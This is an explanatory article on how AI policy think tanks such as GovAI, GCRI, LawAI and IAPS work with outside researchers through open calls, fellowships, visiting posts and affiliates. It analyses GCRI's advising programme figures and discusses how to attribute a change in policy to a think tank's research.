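# How AI policy think tanks work with outside researchers

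## Why think tanks work with outside researchers

An AI policy think tank produces research and advice on artificial intelligence for decision-makers in governments and companies. Its staff might study how to regulate the most capable AI models, how AI affects jobs, or how the United States and China compete over AI. Most of these think tanks are small and do much of their work with people they do not permanently employ, such as visiting fellows, volunteers, professors and company scientists.

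Scholars have never agreed on what "think tank" covers. Medvetz, in *Think Tanks as an Emergent Field*, calls the concept "fuzzy, mutable, and contentious". Stone and Ladi (2017), in *Policy Analysis & Think Tanks In Comparative Perspective*, broadly describe think tanks as bodies inside or outside government that carry out research, analysis and communication for policy development. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) fits that description. Its researchers publish papers and write private analysis for particular governments and companies, and it runs programmes to train people for the field.

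### Where a think tank differs from its neighbours

University departments write mainly for other scholars. Stone and Ladi use a standard distinction between research *on* policy, which is reflective and academic, and research *for* policy, which assesses whether a measure works or will work. Many think tanks do both. A department can sustain itself on research on policy alone, but a think tank that tried to would soon lose its reason to exist. The division between universities and think tanks is not strict. Universities have opened their own policy centres, and GovAI was part of a university for three years.

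An advocacy group starts from the outcome it wants and campaigns for it. The border between advocacy groups and think tanks is unclear, since some think tanks are openly ideological and some campaign groups employ good analysts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that began in technical safety research, is a borderline case. Its paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists open research questions, but also takes the position that nobody should build AI that could cause human extinction unless there is justified confidence in a good outcome.

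Model evaluators test AI systems directly, for instance to see whether a chatbot gives useful help with a dangerous biology task. A think tank is more likely to ask what the test result means. For example, in a report on bioterrorism that GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) summarises, Luca Righetti supposed that AI raised by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates able to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. He estimated that the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, which would mean about 12,000 extra expected deaths a year. He based that figure on past cases, expert estimates and base rates, not on model tests of his own, and attached high uncertainty to it.

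An AI company's policy team knows the company's models far better than any outsider does, but its employer has a stake in what it concludes. Think tank researchers can advise the same company, but the company decides what to adopt. GovAI's researchers, for example, advise on safety frameworks, which are developers' written policies on which model capabilities require which safeguards.

### From a few small groups to 2026

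Tony Barrett and Seth Baum started the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) in 2011 to study threats to civilisation as a whole, including AI. GovAI began at Yale University in 2016 under the political scientist Allan Dafoe, moved to Oxford in 2018 and left in 2021 to become an independent non-profit. Other groups also appeared, many of them attached to universities. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* lists the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) among the new organisations of the 2010s.

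Some early money went to networks of existing institutions. The MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center ran a joint initiative on the ethics and governance of AI from 2017 to 2022. It gave about $23 million to 39 grantees, according to the Knight Foundation (2022). Working with outsiders was also normal early on. GovAI's *Annual Report 2020* advertised for fellows, collaborators and senior visitors.

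The field then grew quickly, though not every organisation did. MIRI turned towards policy and communications from mid-2023. The Global Center on AI Governance opened in South Africa in 2024, and *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) credits it with influencing AI policy across Africa. GovAI had 40 full-time staff, including visitors, at the end of 2025 and spent $11.9 million that year, almost double its 2024 spending. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group, grew from 20 to 28 staff in 2025 and spent $5.1 million, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

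For comparison, a 2004 survey that Stone and Ladi cite found that most think tanks had a dozen or so researchers and $2 million to $3.5 million a year. GovAI has outgrown that, while GCRI peaked at five people in 2021–2022 and had one core member, Baum, left by the end of 2024. In GCRI's *2024 Annual Report* (2024), Baum partly blames a field that prefers work on single risks to work across them, but he takes full responsibility.

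### What each side gains

An organisation of one to five people has an obvious reason to seek outside help, but larger ones also make the case for it. "There is only so much we can achieve on our own," write the staff of LawAI, who add that a field with a single source of advice copes badly with a stream of new legal questions. The European Union's AI Act has 113 articles and 13 annexes. LawAI's commentary covers only the parts on general-purpose models, but it still took a dozen outside contributors as well as a team of in-house editors.

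Outside researchers also bring knowledge that a small staff can't cover. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with an unusually good record at prediction) reviewed Righetti's epidemic estimate and reached similar medians. Visits also let a think tank assess researchers before offering them a longer-term job. In 2025, GovAI gave longer-term research posts to three people who had first come for a year.

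Outside researchers can also benefit a think tank after they leave. Stone and Ladi suggest that a think tank's lasting influence comes more from the analysts it trains, who carry its habits of thought into government, than from its papers. If they are right, a fellowship may be worth running even if it produces no memorable publication, but its success is much harder to judge.

Outside researchers may want career advice, an introduction, a salary, a publication, or a way to reach decision-makers. GCRI (2020) held advising calls and made introductions for people who answered its public invitation. GovAI has posted some of its visiting scholars to the British technology ministry and to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that also sets AI principles. Few junior researchers could arrange such a posting, called a secondment, on their own.

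Supervising outside researchers takes time from research, although GCRI's staff reported that their own projects gained from it. Stone and Ladi warn that tight budgets push think tanks to rely on interns as cheap labour, and that having too many interns can put the quality of the research in doubt.

### The arrangements

Most of this work happens through six arrangements. Open calls and fellowships are the ones outsiders can apply for. An affiliate works elsewhere but has a formal link to the think tank, and some have links to several organisations. Claire Dennis, who co-wrote *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026), is a research scholar at GovAI, an affiliate of an Oxford institute and an adviser to a United Nations research centre. The paper is also an example of joint authorship, with contributors from Google DeepMind, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and several think tanks.

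Under a paid proposal, an organisation invites ideas and pays the winners to develop them. The result may be a policy memo, which is a short document proposing a specific action to a specific decision-maker, or a much larger project. Davidson describes how CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, offers three years of funding to a team of at least six experts to design and put into practice a new approach to AI governance.

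An advisory panel comments on work that others draft. The Future Society, a think tank, had two months to write *Areas for Future Action in Responsible AI* for an expert group of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, before that body's first plenary. The experts met, answered a questionnaire, gave interviews and left more than 400 comments on the drafts.

| Arrangement | Entry barrier | Length | Payment | Who controls the text |
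|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open call | Low: an email and a CV at GCRI | One short call, or months of work | Mostly none; small sums for a few | The think tank sets the project; active contributors may become co-authors |
| Fellowship | High: competitive selection | Three months at GovAI; a year for its visiting scholars | Usually a salary or stipend | The fellow, under a supervisor |
| Affiliate post | Appointment, usually on the strength of earlier work | Runs alongside another job | Main salary comes from elsewhere | Usually the affiliate |
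| Paid proposal | High: a winning pitch | Set by the contract; three years at CIFAR | Fee or grant | The author drafts; the payer chooses what to fund |
| Advisory panel | Invitation | Two months for The Future Society; others vary | Varies, often none | The think tank drafts; members comment |
| Joint paper | A working contact with a co-author | Until publication | Usually each author's own employer | All the authors |

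Real programmes mix these arrangements. LawAI's commentary has outside authors, like a joint paper, and in-house editors, like a think tank's own report. The last column matters when a think tank cites the eminent people who took part, because a panel member who commented on a draft, unlike a co-author, has not endorsed it.

### Output, uptake and effect

An *output* is something a programme produced, such as a paper, a workshop or a trained fellow. *Uptake* means that someone with the power to act adopted the output, for example by writing a proposal into a law or a company policy. An *effect* is what then changed in the world. TASO's *Contribution analysis briefing*, a guide from a British centre for evidence on higher education, makes a similar distinction based on how much control a programme has. A programme largely controls its outputs, directly influences the immediate results, and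 only indirectly influences whatever follows.

Think tanks mostly measure their outputs, which are easy to count. The Hewlett Foundation, which funds think tanks, describes a meeting at which a discussion of impact quickly returned to numbers of papers, events and tweets. Uptake is harder to trace. *Say it with confidence* (2025), from On Think Tanks, an advisory group for the sector, points out that research is also used in ways its authors never foresaw and reaches junior officials who shape policy later. A search for adopted clauses will miss both kinds of influence.

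### Four checks for attribution

Suppose a government does what a think tank recommended. Attribution means showing that the recommendation brought this about, and that it would not have happened anyway. Four questions help:

1. Timing: did the proposal come before the decision?
2. Match: does the adopted text contain what the proposal asked for?
3. Channel: does any record show how the proposal reached the people who decided?
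4. Rival explanations: what else could account for the change?

Checking whether research arrived before a decision rules out a surprising number of claims that it had influence. Rich (2009), in *Policy Influence*, recounts how a Senate aide in 1971 received a careful think tank analysis of the supersonic transport programme days after the Senate had voted on it. It is easier to wrongly credit a study published after a minister has privately decided but before the announcement. The minister may cite the study to justify the decision, and publication dates alone cannot show that the decision came first.

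In April 2025, LawAI sent comments on definitions, whistleblower protection and liability directly to California's working group on frontier AI. The final report appeared in June, so the comments arrived early enough to influence it. LawAI's staff say they were satisfied with the report, but that is weak evidence that it reflects their comments. Better evidence would come from comparing the draft and final report to see whether specific changes match what LawAI proposed.

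A channel can be a submission, minutes of a meeting, a citation, a secondment or testimony. The 2025 essay from On Think Tanks argues that evaluators should accept it as evidence of impact when varied and well-informed insiders say that an organisation was instrumental. That seems right for identifying the channel, because insiders often know things that no document records. They are less reliable on what would have happened without the organisation, and some of them may owe it a grant or a career.

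Most claims that a think tank changed policy fail because other explanations are plausible. A post by On Think Tanks lists the usual ones: the change was coming anyway, other groups said the same thing, or the study only sped up the change. Stone and Ladi add that governments sometimes use a think tank to lend respectability to a policy they had already chosen. The problem remains even when think tank staff help with the drafting. GovAI's director of policy was a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and LawAI's director gave legal advice on its safety chapter. Both were among the participants in a shared process, so neither think tank can claim the text as its own.

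Evaluators often retreat at this point from claiming attribution to claiming *contribution*, which means only that a programme helped. The Center for Evaluation Innovation's *Contribution Analysis in Policy Work* describes the method. The evaluator writes down how the programme should have led to the change, lists rival explanations, gathers evidence, and revises the account where challenges to it succeed. The earlier On Think Tanks post objects that contribution is just partial attribution and needs the same comparison with what would have happened without the study. The objection is sound, but the method still has some use because it makes the evaluator write down the rival explanations.

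Suppose a think tank fellow publishes a memo in March urging AI developers to let employees report safety concerns to an outside ombudsman, who must reply within 15 working days. The memo is the output. If a developer adopts a policy in October with an ombudsman and a 15-day deadline, that policy is the uptake.

The company's drafts then come to light. A February version already includes the ombudsman, so the memo fails the timing test for that part. The deadline passes the tests of timing, match and channel, since it first appears in July and minutes show that the fellow presented the memo to the company's lawyers in June. The only remaining alternative explanation is a May bill that would have required a reply within 30 days. The bill could explain why the company wanted a deadline at all, but not why it chose 15 days. The memo probably supplied the 15-day figure and perhaps helped to bring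 about the deadline. Whether there was any effect depends on what happens once an employee uses the ombudsman, and by October nobody has.

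## Open calls for advice and collaboration

An open call requires less of outside researchers than any other arrangement think tanks use. GCRI, a small institute that studies threats to civilisation as a whole, issued one every year from 2019 to 2024, called the Advising and Collaboration Program. It published figures for every round, and the 2024 round appears to have been the last.

In 2018, the year before the first call, GCRI had about 1.5 full-time workers and a budget of around $140,000, according to its *Global Catastrophic Risk Institute 2018 2019 updates*. It wanted to grow, and in a letter to supporters after the first round, GCRI (2019) called the programme "tremendously successful" and asked for up to $1.5 million. Most of what outsiders know about the programme comes from what GCRI has written for its supporters, and several of its yearly summaries end with an appeal for donations.

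### How a round worked

In *GCRI Call for Advisees and Collaborators*, Robert de Neufville, then GCRI's director of communications, described the first call as preliminary and informal. He asked people to email him a CV, the name of their city, and a short description of their background, their interests and what they hoped to get from the contact. He did not ask for references or a research proposal. The 2021 call added one optional item, ideas for how the person could contribute to GCRI's projects.

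The staff then decided whom to speak to. In 2019 they considered how well each person fit their projects and expertise, how much the person needed advice, and how much the person might do to reduce catastrophic risk. Seth Baum, the executive director, took most of the calls with people in Europe from New York, and de Neufville took most of those with people in Asia and the Pacific from Honolulu. On a call they might suggest reading, jobs, graduate schools or a research project. Afterwards they privately introduced participants to each other or to people in the staff's networks.

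In the first year GCRI also held five group calls on particular topics. Twenty-six people took part. Fourteen had come through the open call, and the other 12 were GCRI affiliates or outside colleagues.

Most participants had only a call or two. A few joined a project, where they might help with a survey, comment on a draft, do outreach or become co-authors. Payment for this work was rare. GCRI had no budget for new collaborators in 2019, so all contributors were volunteers. In 2020 it paid small sums to selected people who had made substantial contributions, and it publicly regretted that it could not pay more of them. GCRI's 2021 call again offered some money for project work. In *Open Call for Advisees and Collaborators, September 2024*, Baum (2024) mentioned no funding, listed no projects and asked people to write to him directly.

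Apart from staff time, the programme's main expense in 2019 was a $150 subscription to Zoom. The staff time was substantial for an organisation that never had more than five people. If each call took two hours, including reading the CV beforehand and writing introductions afterwards, the 99 calls that GCRI held in 2021 would have taken about 200 hours, or five weeks of one person's work.

### The AI projects of January 2020

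GCRI usually invited inquiries about any catastrophic risk, but its narrower January 2020 call listed nine AI projects, all funded by a donor named Gordon Irlam, and described the people it wanted for each. In *Updates*, a running list of his news, Baum (2026) records a new donation of $250,000 for AI work in 2020. The table shows how many respondents later expressed interest in each project. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that could match people across a wide range of tasks.

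| Project | Aim | People interested |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate governance of AI | Get for-profit developers to act in the public interest, even against their financial interest | 19 |
| AGI survey and interviews | Update a 2017 survey of projects trying to build AGI, and interview people who work on them | 14 |
| International institutions | Assess and promote international bodies for governing AI | 14 |
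| National security | Study how military AI affects catastrophic risk, for example the risk of nuclear war | 10 |
| Transfer of safety techniques | Get safety methods devised outside AI projects adopted inside them | 8 |
| Collective action | Encourage cooperation between AI developers and avoid dangerous competition | 5 |
| Anthropocentrism in AI ethics | Examine human-centred bias in AI ethics | 5 |
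| Expert judgment | Improve the use of expert opinion in research on long-term AI | 5 |
| Global strategy for AGI | Keep the world secure while rival parties develop and use AGI | No figure published |

These numbers add up to 80, but only 60 people responded, so some of them named more than one project. Naming a project in an email takes little effort, and the figures don't show how many people did any work on the projects they named.

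An open call is a poor way to find experts on a subject with almost no literature, because few people think of themselves as working on it. GCRI had announced that it especially wanted expertise on two of the nine projects, corporate governance and the transfer of safety techniques. Corporate governance drew the most interest, and the transfer project drew eight people. A year later the transfer project attracted only four of 96 respondents, while 39 chose AI policy. GCRI said in its 2021 call that it had found very little relevant research on transferring safety techniques. It might have done better by writing individually to safety engineers in aviation or medicine.

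### Six rounds in figures

| Year | Period | People who responded | People GCRI spoke to | One-to-one calls | Introductions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | From May | 76 | "More than 50" (a wider count) | 33 | 27 |
| 2020 | January to July | 60 | 36, plus 9 through an online conference | 41 | 13 |
| 2021 | 12 May to 31 October | 96 | 81 | 99 | 44 |
| 2022 | 17 May to 15 October | 73 | 48 | 54 | 22 |
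| 2023 | 14 August to 10 October | 50, including 6 from outside the call | 43 | 44 | 54 |
| 2024 | 22 September to 9 November | 28 | 23 | 23 | 16 |

The 2019 figure for conversations, "more than 50", is not comparable with the others because GCRI counted "substantive interactions" that year, which could include emails and group calls. In GCRI's *Summary of the 2021 Advising and Collaboration Program* (2021), Baum wrote that the staff had spoken with more than twice as many people as in any earlier year. Since they spoke with 81 people in 2021, he must have used a narrower count for 2019 that came to 40 or fewer.

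The 2020 row also has problems. GCRI met nine more people through an online conference but did not say whether its 41 calls included them. It also expected to hold a second round later that year. In its 2021 call, GCRI described the programme it was starting as the third, after those of 2019 and 2020, so either the second 2020 round never happened or GCRI did not count it separately. To its credit, GCRI corrected its 2019 count of advising sessions from 40 to 33, and later clarified that the 36 people of 2020 had all answered the call.

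The weekly number of responses to GCRI's calls stayed fairly steady, at about four in 2021, between three and four in 2022, about five in 2023 and about four in 2024. The totals fell sharply after 2021, but GCRI also counted over much shorter periods. Replies to an announcement probably bunch in the first few weeks, which raises the weekly average for a short period, so interest may have fallen somewhat, though by much less than the 70% drop from 96 to 28 suggests.

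Introductions are the hardest column to interpret because GCRI did not publish what came of them. GCRI's *Summary of the 2022 Advising and Collaboration Program* (2022) reports that staff spoke to 48 people and made 22 introductions. The next year, they spoke to 43 people and made 54 introductions (GCRI, 2023). Some of the rise may be because about half of the 2023 participants wanted careers in AI governance, a field in which GCRI had years of contacts. The totals include every introduction, whether it led to a job or an unanswered email.

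GCRI often claimed that the programme had practically no barrier to entry. That was true of sending the first email, but 24 of the 60 people who responded in 2020 never had a conversation with the staff, and neither did 25 of the 73 in 2022. Some of them may have lost interest, but GCRI was at least partly choosing whom to talk to. It spoke to a higher proportion in the last two rounds, and *Summary of the 2024 Advising and Collaboration Program* (Baum, 2024) reports one-to-one calls with 23 of the 28 people who wrote in.

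GCRI posted the call on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good as effectively as possible. In 2021 it thanked three organisations for sharing the call: the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, the Future of Life Institute, and Women and Non-Binary Altruism Mentorship (WANBAM). All of these reach people who already care about catastrophic risk. Respondents in 2021 came from more than 24 countries, including Tahiti and Jordan. Most lived in the United States or Britain that year, but by 2024 the share had fallen to just under half.

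### What participants did and gained

GCRI published accounts by six participants in the 2021 round on its website. All six are positive, as expected of testimonials published by the organiser, but some of the details are informative.

Allan Suresh, an undergraduate engineer in India, asked GCRI for an internship. GCRI had none to offer, so he joined the programme and worked with Baum on the paper about transferring safety techniques. By his own account, the paper was mostly complete, and he contributed feedback. He then joined a machine ethics project that was still at the stage of exchanging ideas. He had doubted whether he could contribute to AI safety, but the experience persuaded him to carry on.

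Aaron Martin, a doctoral student in sociology at Rutgers University, had followed GCRI for a long time before contacting it. After several conversations, he joined a study of how much attention American policymakers had paid to asteroids and comets over three decades. GCRI had already worked out many of the paper's main ideas. Martin brought a sociologist's training, which he thought was rare in the field outside universities.

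Dakota Norris, a master's student in Canada, first took part in 2019. He received reading lists and introductions, and he volunteered a few hours to format an article for submission. After a period of other work, he returned with a new interest in the place of Indigenous topics in the study of catastrophic risk and began a joint research project. Courtney Tee had just finished a graduate degree when she contacted GCRI. Within a year of her first call, she had a job at a peacemaking organisation, which she credits to the network GCRI helped her build.

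Tee's case is the sort of result the programme aimed for, but it can't show how often such results occurred. She had a new degree and was looking for work, so she might have found a similar job anyway. No comparison group exists for her or anyone else. In years when GCRI lacked time for everybody, it could have drawn lots among the borderline cases to decide whom to advise, then asked both groups two years later what they were doing. Comparing all the people it advised with those it turned down would not have worked, because it had picked the more promising ones. Even a follow-up survey of everyone who responded would have been better than counting calls.

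In 2021, GCRI recognised its most committed participants by naming 12 people as its first fellows (GCRI, 2021). Eight had come through that year's programme and two through earlier ones. Nobody had applied, because GCRI had the idea late in the year and gave the title for work already done. The fellows included undergraduates, university lecturers and a retired US Air Force intelligence officer. About one in twelve of the people who responded in 2021 became a fellow that year, a rough indication of how few respondents to an open call become serious collaborators.

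GCRI named four fellows in 2022 and three in 2024. It called the 2024 group its third, so it seems to have skipped 2023. GCRI (2024) describes the three as working on international peace and East Asia, on the insurance industry and undergraduate education, and on the study of catastrophic risk in Africa. None of the descriptions mentions AI, which dominated the programme in 2020 and 2021.

### Did the programme help GCRI's own research?

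GCRI's staff believed that the time they spent on outsiders also helped their own projects, writing in 2020 that "there can be a synergy between the two".

The best evidence for it comes from the following year. GCRI's *2021 Annual Report* (2021) lists nine new publications, all on AI and all with more than one author, and attributes higher productivity to a growing team and a network of outside collaborators. Baum's list of updates shows who wrote most of them. Pairs of GCRI staff wrote four, including the paper on collective action. Another four, including the paper on corporate governance, had outside co-authors. GCRI staff member McKenna Fitzgerald led the ninth, the updated survey of AGI projects.

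So outsiders contributed to roughly half of that year's publications. That is a lot for such a small institute, but the open call did not necessarily bring them in. The report does not identify which co-authors came through the programme. Victor Galaz of the Stockholm Resilience Centre led one of the four papers, which had more than a dozen authors, so it was unlikely to be a GCRI project that needed volunteers. Andrea Owe, who co-wrote three of the staff papers, first came to GCRI as an intern in 2018, before the programme existed. GCRI also had Irlam's money and new employees in these years, and either could explain the higher output without the call.

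In the participants' own stories, research mostly helped community building rather than the reverse. Suresh joined a paper that was nearly finished, and Martin joined one whose ideas were largely in place, so existing research gave GCRI something to offer newcomers. At the end of 2021, GCRI still expected the collaborations to produce several co-authored papers. By then they had mainly produced drafts and presentations for a conference on risk analysis, where four participants were due to appear.

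Some participants appear to have helped the institute in return. Uliana Certan, who studied international relations, was lead author on one of the group projects she joined. Matthew Rendall, a lecturer at the University of Nottingham and one of the first fellows, helped to advise other participants, which reduced the time staff spent on the programme. John Fogle, the retired intelligence officer, worked on outreach about US military affairs, where a small civilian institute could use the help.

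The claim of synergy is believable for 2021, when GCRI had its largest team and an unusually strong group of collaborators, but it is much weaker as a general rule. In 2022 the staff still spoke to 48 people, but said they collaborated with fewer of them. A newcomer needs someone with time to supervise a project, and GCRI was losing those people. De Neufville left in December 2021. In late 2024 Tony Barrett, the co-founder, moved to the US Department of Homeland Security, which left Baum as the only member of the core team, and GCRI considered closing.

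Volunteers worked without pay, which suits people with a salary, a scholarship or family money and puts off those without them. GCRI tried to make up for this by matching tasks to people's professional interests, and nobody had to give more than a phone call. But it also said that it could have worked with more people if it had been able to pay them, so the lack of pay limited the research as well as raising a question of fairness.

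### The programme since 2024

After the first round, GCRI planned to make the programme permanent. Baum's public accounts of his work give no sign that it ran in 2025 or 2026. His updates, which continue to January 2026, report a new GCRI website in May 2025, a series of articles and two YouTube channels, but no call. They also omit the 2024 call, which did take place, so this is only weak evidence that the programme stopped. On his home page, Baum (2026) describes GCRI's work up to August 2026 in some detail and does not mention the programme. Neither page announces its end. The programme has most likely lapsed or been reduced to answering occasional emails.

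GCRI still works with outsiders, but the recent examples involve people with established careers. In March 2026 it published a symposium on world peace with articles by experts in the field. In August it released a report on militaries and catastrophic risk, which Baum wrote with four colleagues with extensive backgrounds in military affairs and international security.

Baum's view of his profession has also changed. In July 2026 he wrote that experts like him had cut ordinary citizens out of policymaking by giving neutral advice straight to officials. He now wants experts to help citizens organise. He does not connect this change with the programme, which mostly advised people on how to become experts, but it may have made reviving the programme less attractive to him.

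### Other low-barrier schemes

In 2019 GCRI saw a gap between introductory career advice, such as that of 80,000 Hours, and programmes that required people to move to a place like Oxford. Other schemes work in the same gap, including WANBAM, which matches people with mentors and can lead them into research indirectly. Certan read 80,000 Hours' material, applied successfully to WANBAM for a mentor, and through it met Fitzgerald at GCRI. She started work on military AI only after that. The open call was the last of several steps for her, and the earlier ones had already tested her interest.

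The Future Impact Group offers part-time research projects, each under a lead who usually works elsewhere. *Meet our project leads!* lists 13 researchers and one organisation, the model evaluator METR. Three of the researchers hold posts at GovAI and three work at Google DeepMind. Their subjects include British AI policy, the economic effects of AI, AI hardware, and ways to verify compliance with AI rules.

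This spreads the work of supervision. At GCRI a newcomer depended on Baum and a handful of colleagues, and the programme shrank when the team did. If one of the Future Impact Group's leads drops out, the others can carry on. A participant also gets to work with someone inside a larger think tank or an AI company, whereas GCRI could only make introductions. But a lead with a full-time job elsewhere may have little time for a part-time assistant, and the group cannot offer a job at GovAI or Google DeepMind to anyone who does well. Its page on the leads describes their careers but has no figures on participants, pay or finished papers that could be compared with GCRI's yearly counts.

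## Fellowships, visiting posts and affiliates

GCRI's volunteers fitted their research around a job or a degree, whereas fellows are paid to do research for a few months, usually full-time and under a supervisor. A fellowship costs a think tank far more per person than a phone call, so think tanks that offer them turn away nearly all applicants. In 2025, GovAI received about 18,000 applications and took 81 fellows.

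### Getting into GovAI

In 2025, GovAI ran its three-month fellowship twice in London and, for the first time, once in Washington. For the London round starting in January 2027, GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* lists a £12,000 salary, help with travel, weekday lunches and, for those who need one, a temporary work visa. Applicants need no particular degree.

GovAI candidates go through three rounds. The first is a written application, after which the better candidates take a 20-minute automated test of abstract reasoning. The second is a paid work test, which candidates do remotely. The third is an interview, with reference checks. GovAI looks for clear and even-handed writing, relevant expertise, and good judgement about which questions to pursue. It also wants "a serious interest in using your career to contribute to AI governance".

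GovAI's annual report gives two totals for the organisation's 2025 fellows: 81 in the chapter on its talent programmes and 74 in the director's opening letter. The report does not explain the difference. The chapter also gives a 125% rise on the year before, which is consistent with its total of 81 because it implies exactly 36 fellows in 2024.

GovAI's acceptance rate in 2025 was 0.45%, or about one in 220, if it took 81 fellows, and about one in 240 if it took 74. Applications nearly doubled from 9,700 in 2024, but the number of places grew faster, so GovAI was probably a little easier to get into in 2025 than in 2024, when it accepted about one in 270 applicants.

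These rates are rough. If GovAI kept to its present timetable, the fellows who arrived in January 2025 had applied in 2024, and some of the 2025 applications were for places in January 2026. Adding the two years together reduces this mismatch and gives 117 fellows from 27,700 applications, or 0.42%. Someone who applied for both London and Washington may count twice, and anyone who turned down an offer does not count as a fellow.

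The rate also doesn't show how many of the 18,000 had a realistic chance. An unsigned analysis of MATS, a research fellowship in AI safety, reports about 2,200 applicants and 120 offers for its summer 2026 round, which is more than one in 20. That is about twelve times GovAI's rate, but the gap doesn't show that GovAI's fellows are better, because GovAI may attract more people who have little chance. The odds for someone who reaches the work test would be more informative, but GovAI's annual report does not give them.

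If each of the 18,000 applications took two hours, the total was 36,000 hours, or about 20 years of full-time work. That is roughly the combined time 81 people spend in three-month posts. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that organisations should at least send rejection letters that redirect applicants and help them improve.

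### Three other programmes

LawAI offers paid fellowships to graduate law students, academics and professionals. Each fellow has a research mentor and works on American law, EU law or longer-range legal ideas. Fellows can also spend a week together in Washington or Cambridge. LawAI received 6,089 applications in 2025, up from 638 in 2024. The 2025 total probably includes applications for a new winter fellowship, but the summer programme alone drew 4,971, nearly eight times the previous year's total. LawAI calls the summer fellowship highly selective, though the report's chapter on fellowships does not give the number of places.

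The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that works on AI, national security and geopolitics, offers up to 45 places in its *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*. Fellows receive $18,000 for three months and senior fellows $24,000, with $3,000 more for those based in Washington or London. After two weeks together in Washington, fellows can work remotely, which GovAI's London fellows normally cannot do.

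IAPS had twelve fellows in 2024, its first year. Its *2025 AI Policy Fellows* lists 27 people, and its *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists 28. Ten of the 28 are senior fellows, including a retired US Army officer who taught philosophy at West Point and a former assistant director-general of UNESCO. The most junior are undergraduates in computer science and mathematics.

Imperial College London runs a fellowship for people who already work in government. Imperial Policy Forum's *From Theory to Practice* describes the 2025 round, in which 20 civil servants took part. The fellowship would be better judged by whether they handled AI differently once back in their departments than by job placements, since they already had government jobs. GovAI has a similar scheme for American policy professionals, who spend five hours a week on it for 12 weeks and keep their jobs.

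### From question to publication

A GovAI research fellow spends the first two weeks exploring the field before settling on a proposal. A supervisor from GovAI's staff or wider network helps shape it. Research managers coach the fellows and advise them on which project and what kind of publication would be most useful. In Washington, each manager is responsible for about ten fellows.

Researchers who choose their own topics can take on projects that a think tank would be unlikely to assign. Calvin Duff, a British diplomat with two years of training in Cantonese and written Chinese, used his GovAI fellowship to study how Chinese online media discuss Western essays on transformative AI, which few people on any think tank's staff could have done.

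During the project, fellows meet their supervisors (weekly in GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*) and present unfinished work to one another for comment. They may produce a report, a journal article, an opinion piece or a blog post. A journal will send an article to independent referees, but a blog post may get no review beyond GovAI and its network. GovAI mentions no compulsory review before publication in its description of the London fellowship.

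IAPS usually puts a fellow into a supervisor's existing line of work and accepts only a few independent projects in each cohort. Mentors make the final decision on whom they take. A research fellow scopes a question with the supervisor, then takes main responsibility for the analysis and writing. Fellows meet their mentor and an IAPS manager every week and present their project in the final week. This arrangement gives the fellow at least one expert who needs the result, but makes it harder to pursue a question that the staff have overlooked.

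Three months is a short time to do this, and more than half of the last IAPS cohort extended their stay by four to twelve weeks.

The fellow's name usually goes on the work, but it may be hard to tell from a list of publications that the author was a fellow. Julius Hattingh, one of LawAI's 2025 summer fellows, is the sole author of an article on trade secrets and AI transparency rules that LawAI lists among its featured publications. Other fellows contribute to larger works. One of LawAI's EU fellows said the "thorough review process" for its commentary on the AI Act improved their reasoning and writing. GovAI's list of 2025 publications does not mark which authors were fellows at the time, so readers cannot tell from it how many of the 81 fellows published anything.

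GovAI and IAPS both have an applied track for fellows who want to work in operations, events, communications or policy engagement instead of producing research. At IAPS, Yvette Bourcicot, a former senior US Army official, worked with The Future Society to help implement state AI safety laws. GovAI's applied fellows choose from projects that GovAI or its partners propose. The partners have included the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and two foundations that also fund GovAI.

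### A year at GovAI, or in a government office

Research Scholars stay at GovAI for a year and can work on several projects. They may write papers, advise policymakers or start an organisation. GovAI had 15 in 2025 and planned for 18 to 20 in 2026.

Visiting scholars do a large part of GovAI's research. GovAI's *Team* page lists 15 scholars, including one senior scholar, and only eight Research Fellows, who despite their title are staff on renewable two-year contracts. A think tank with so many visitors can quickly bring in people who know a new subject, but it has to replace them every year or offer them a longer contract. An outsider who wants to follow up on a scholar's paper may also find that the author has left.

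Amelia Michael's year led to a typical scholar's publication, a report she wrote alone. She compared the cost of a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre in the United States and the United Arab Emirates and found similar totals. American companies' interest in building in the Emirates therefore probably had another cause, such as subsidies or a wish to hedge against delays at home. She called the estimates provisional because nobody had yet built a data centre of that size in the Emirates. Michael has since moved to another think tank and is now an adjunct fellow at GovAI.

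Some scholars spend part of the year on secondment. In 2025 GovAI sent two people to the OECD, where they supported the unit that studies possible futures. It also sent people to the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but does not say how many or what they worked on. Some of the secondments were full-time and others part-time.

A think tank's influence through secondments is hard to trace. The channel is clear, because a secondment places a researcher in policy discussions with officials. But the secondee's drafts usually become the department's documents, without the secondee's name, and outsiders can't compare them with what the department would have written otherwise. The department may also have requested that researcher because officials already liked their ideas.

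Former scholars often move permanently into the same kinds of institutions. Scholars who left GovAI in 2025 went to the AI Security Institute, Microsoft and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Two former LawAI scholars joined the European AI Office in 2025, and two more had accepted offers to start in 2026. The office oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose models. It is unclear who would have taken these jobs without the scholarships.

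GovAI now also offers people who want to start an organisation a year's salary, plus $150,000 in seed funding from partner funders. It hopes to repeat the success of alumni who founded groups such as the Safe AI Forum, which organises international discussions on AI safety.

### Affiliates

GovAI's team page lists 24 affiliates and two adjunct fellows, including professors, think tank directors and the chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute. Four of them work at Google DeepMind, which is a conflict of interest for a think tank that advises AI developers.

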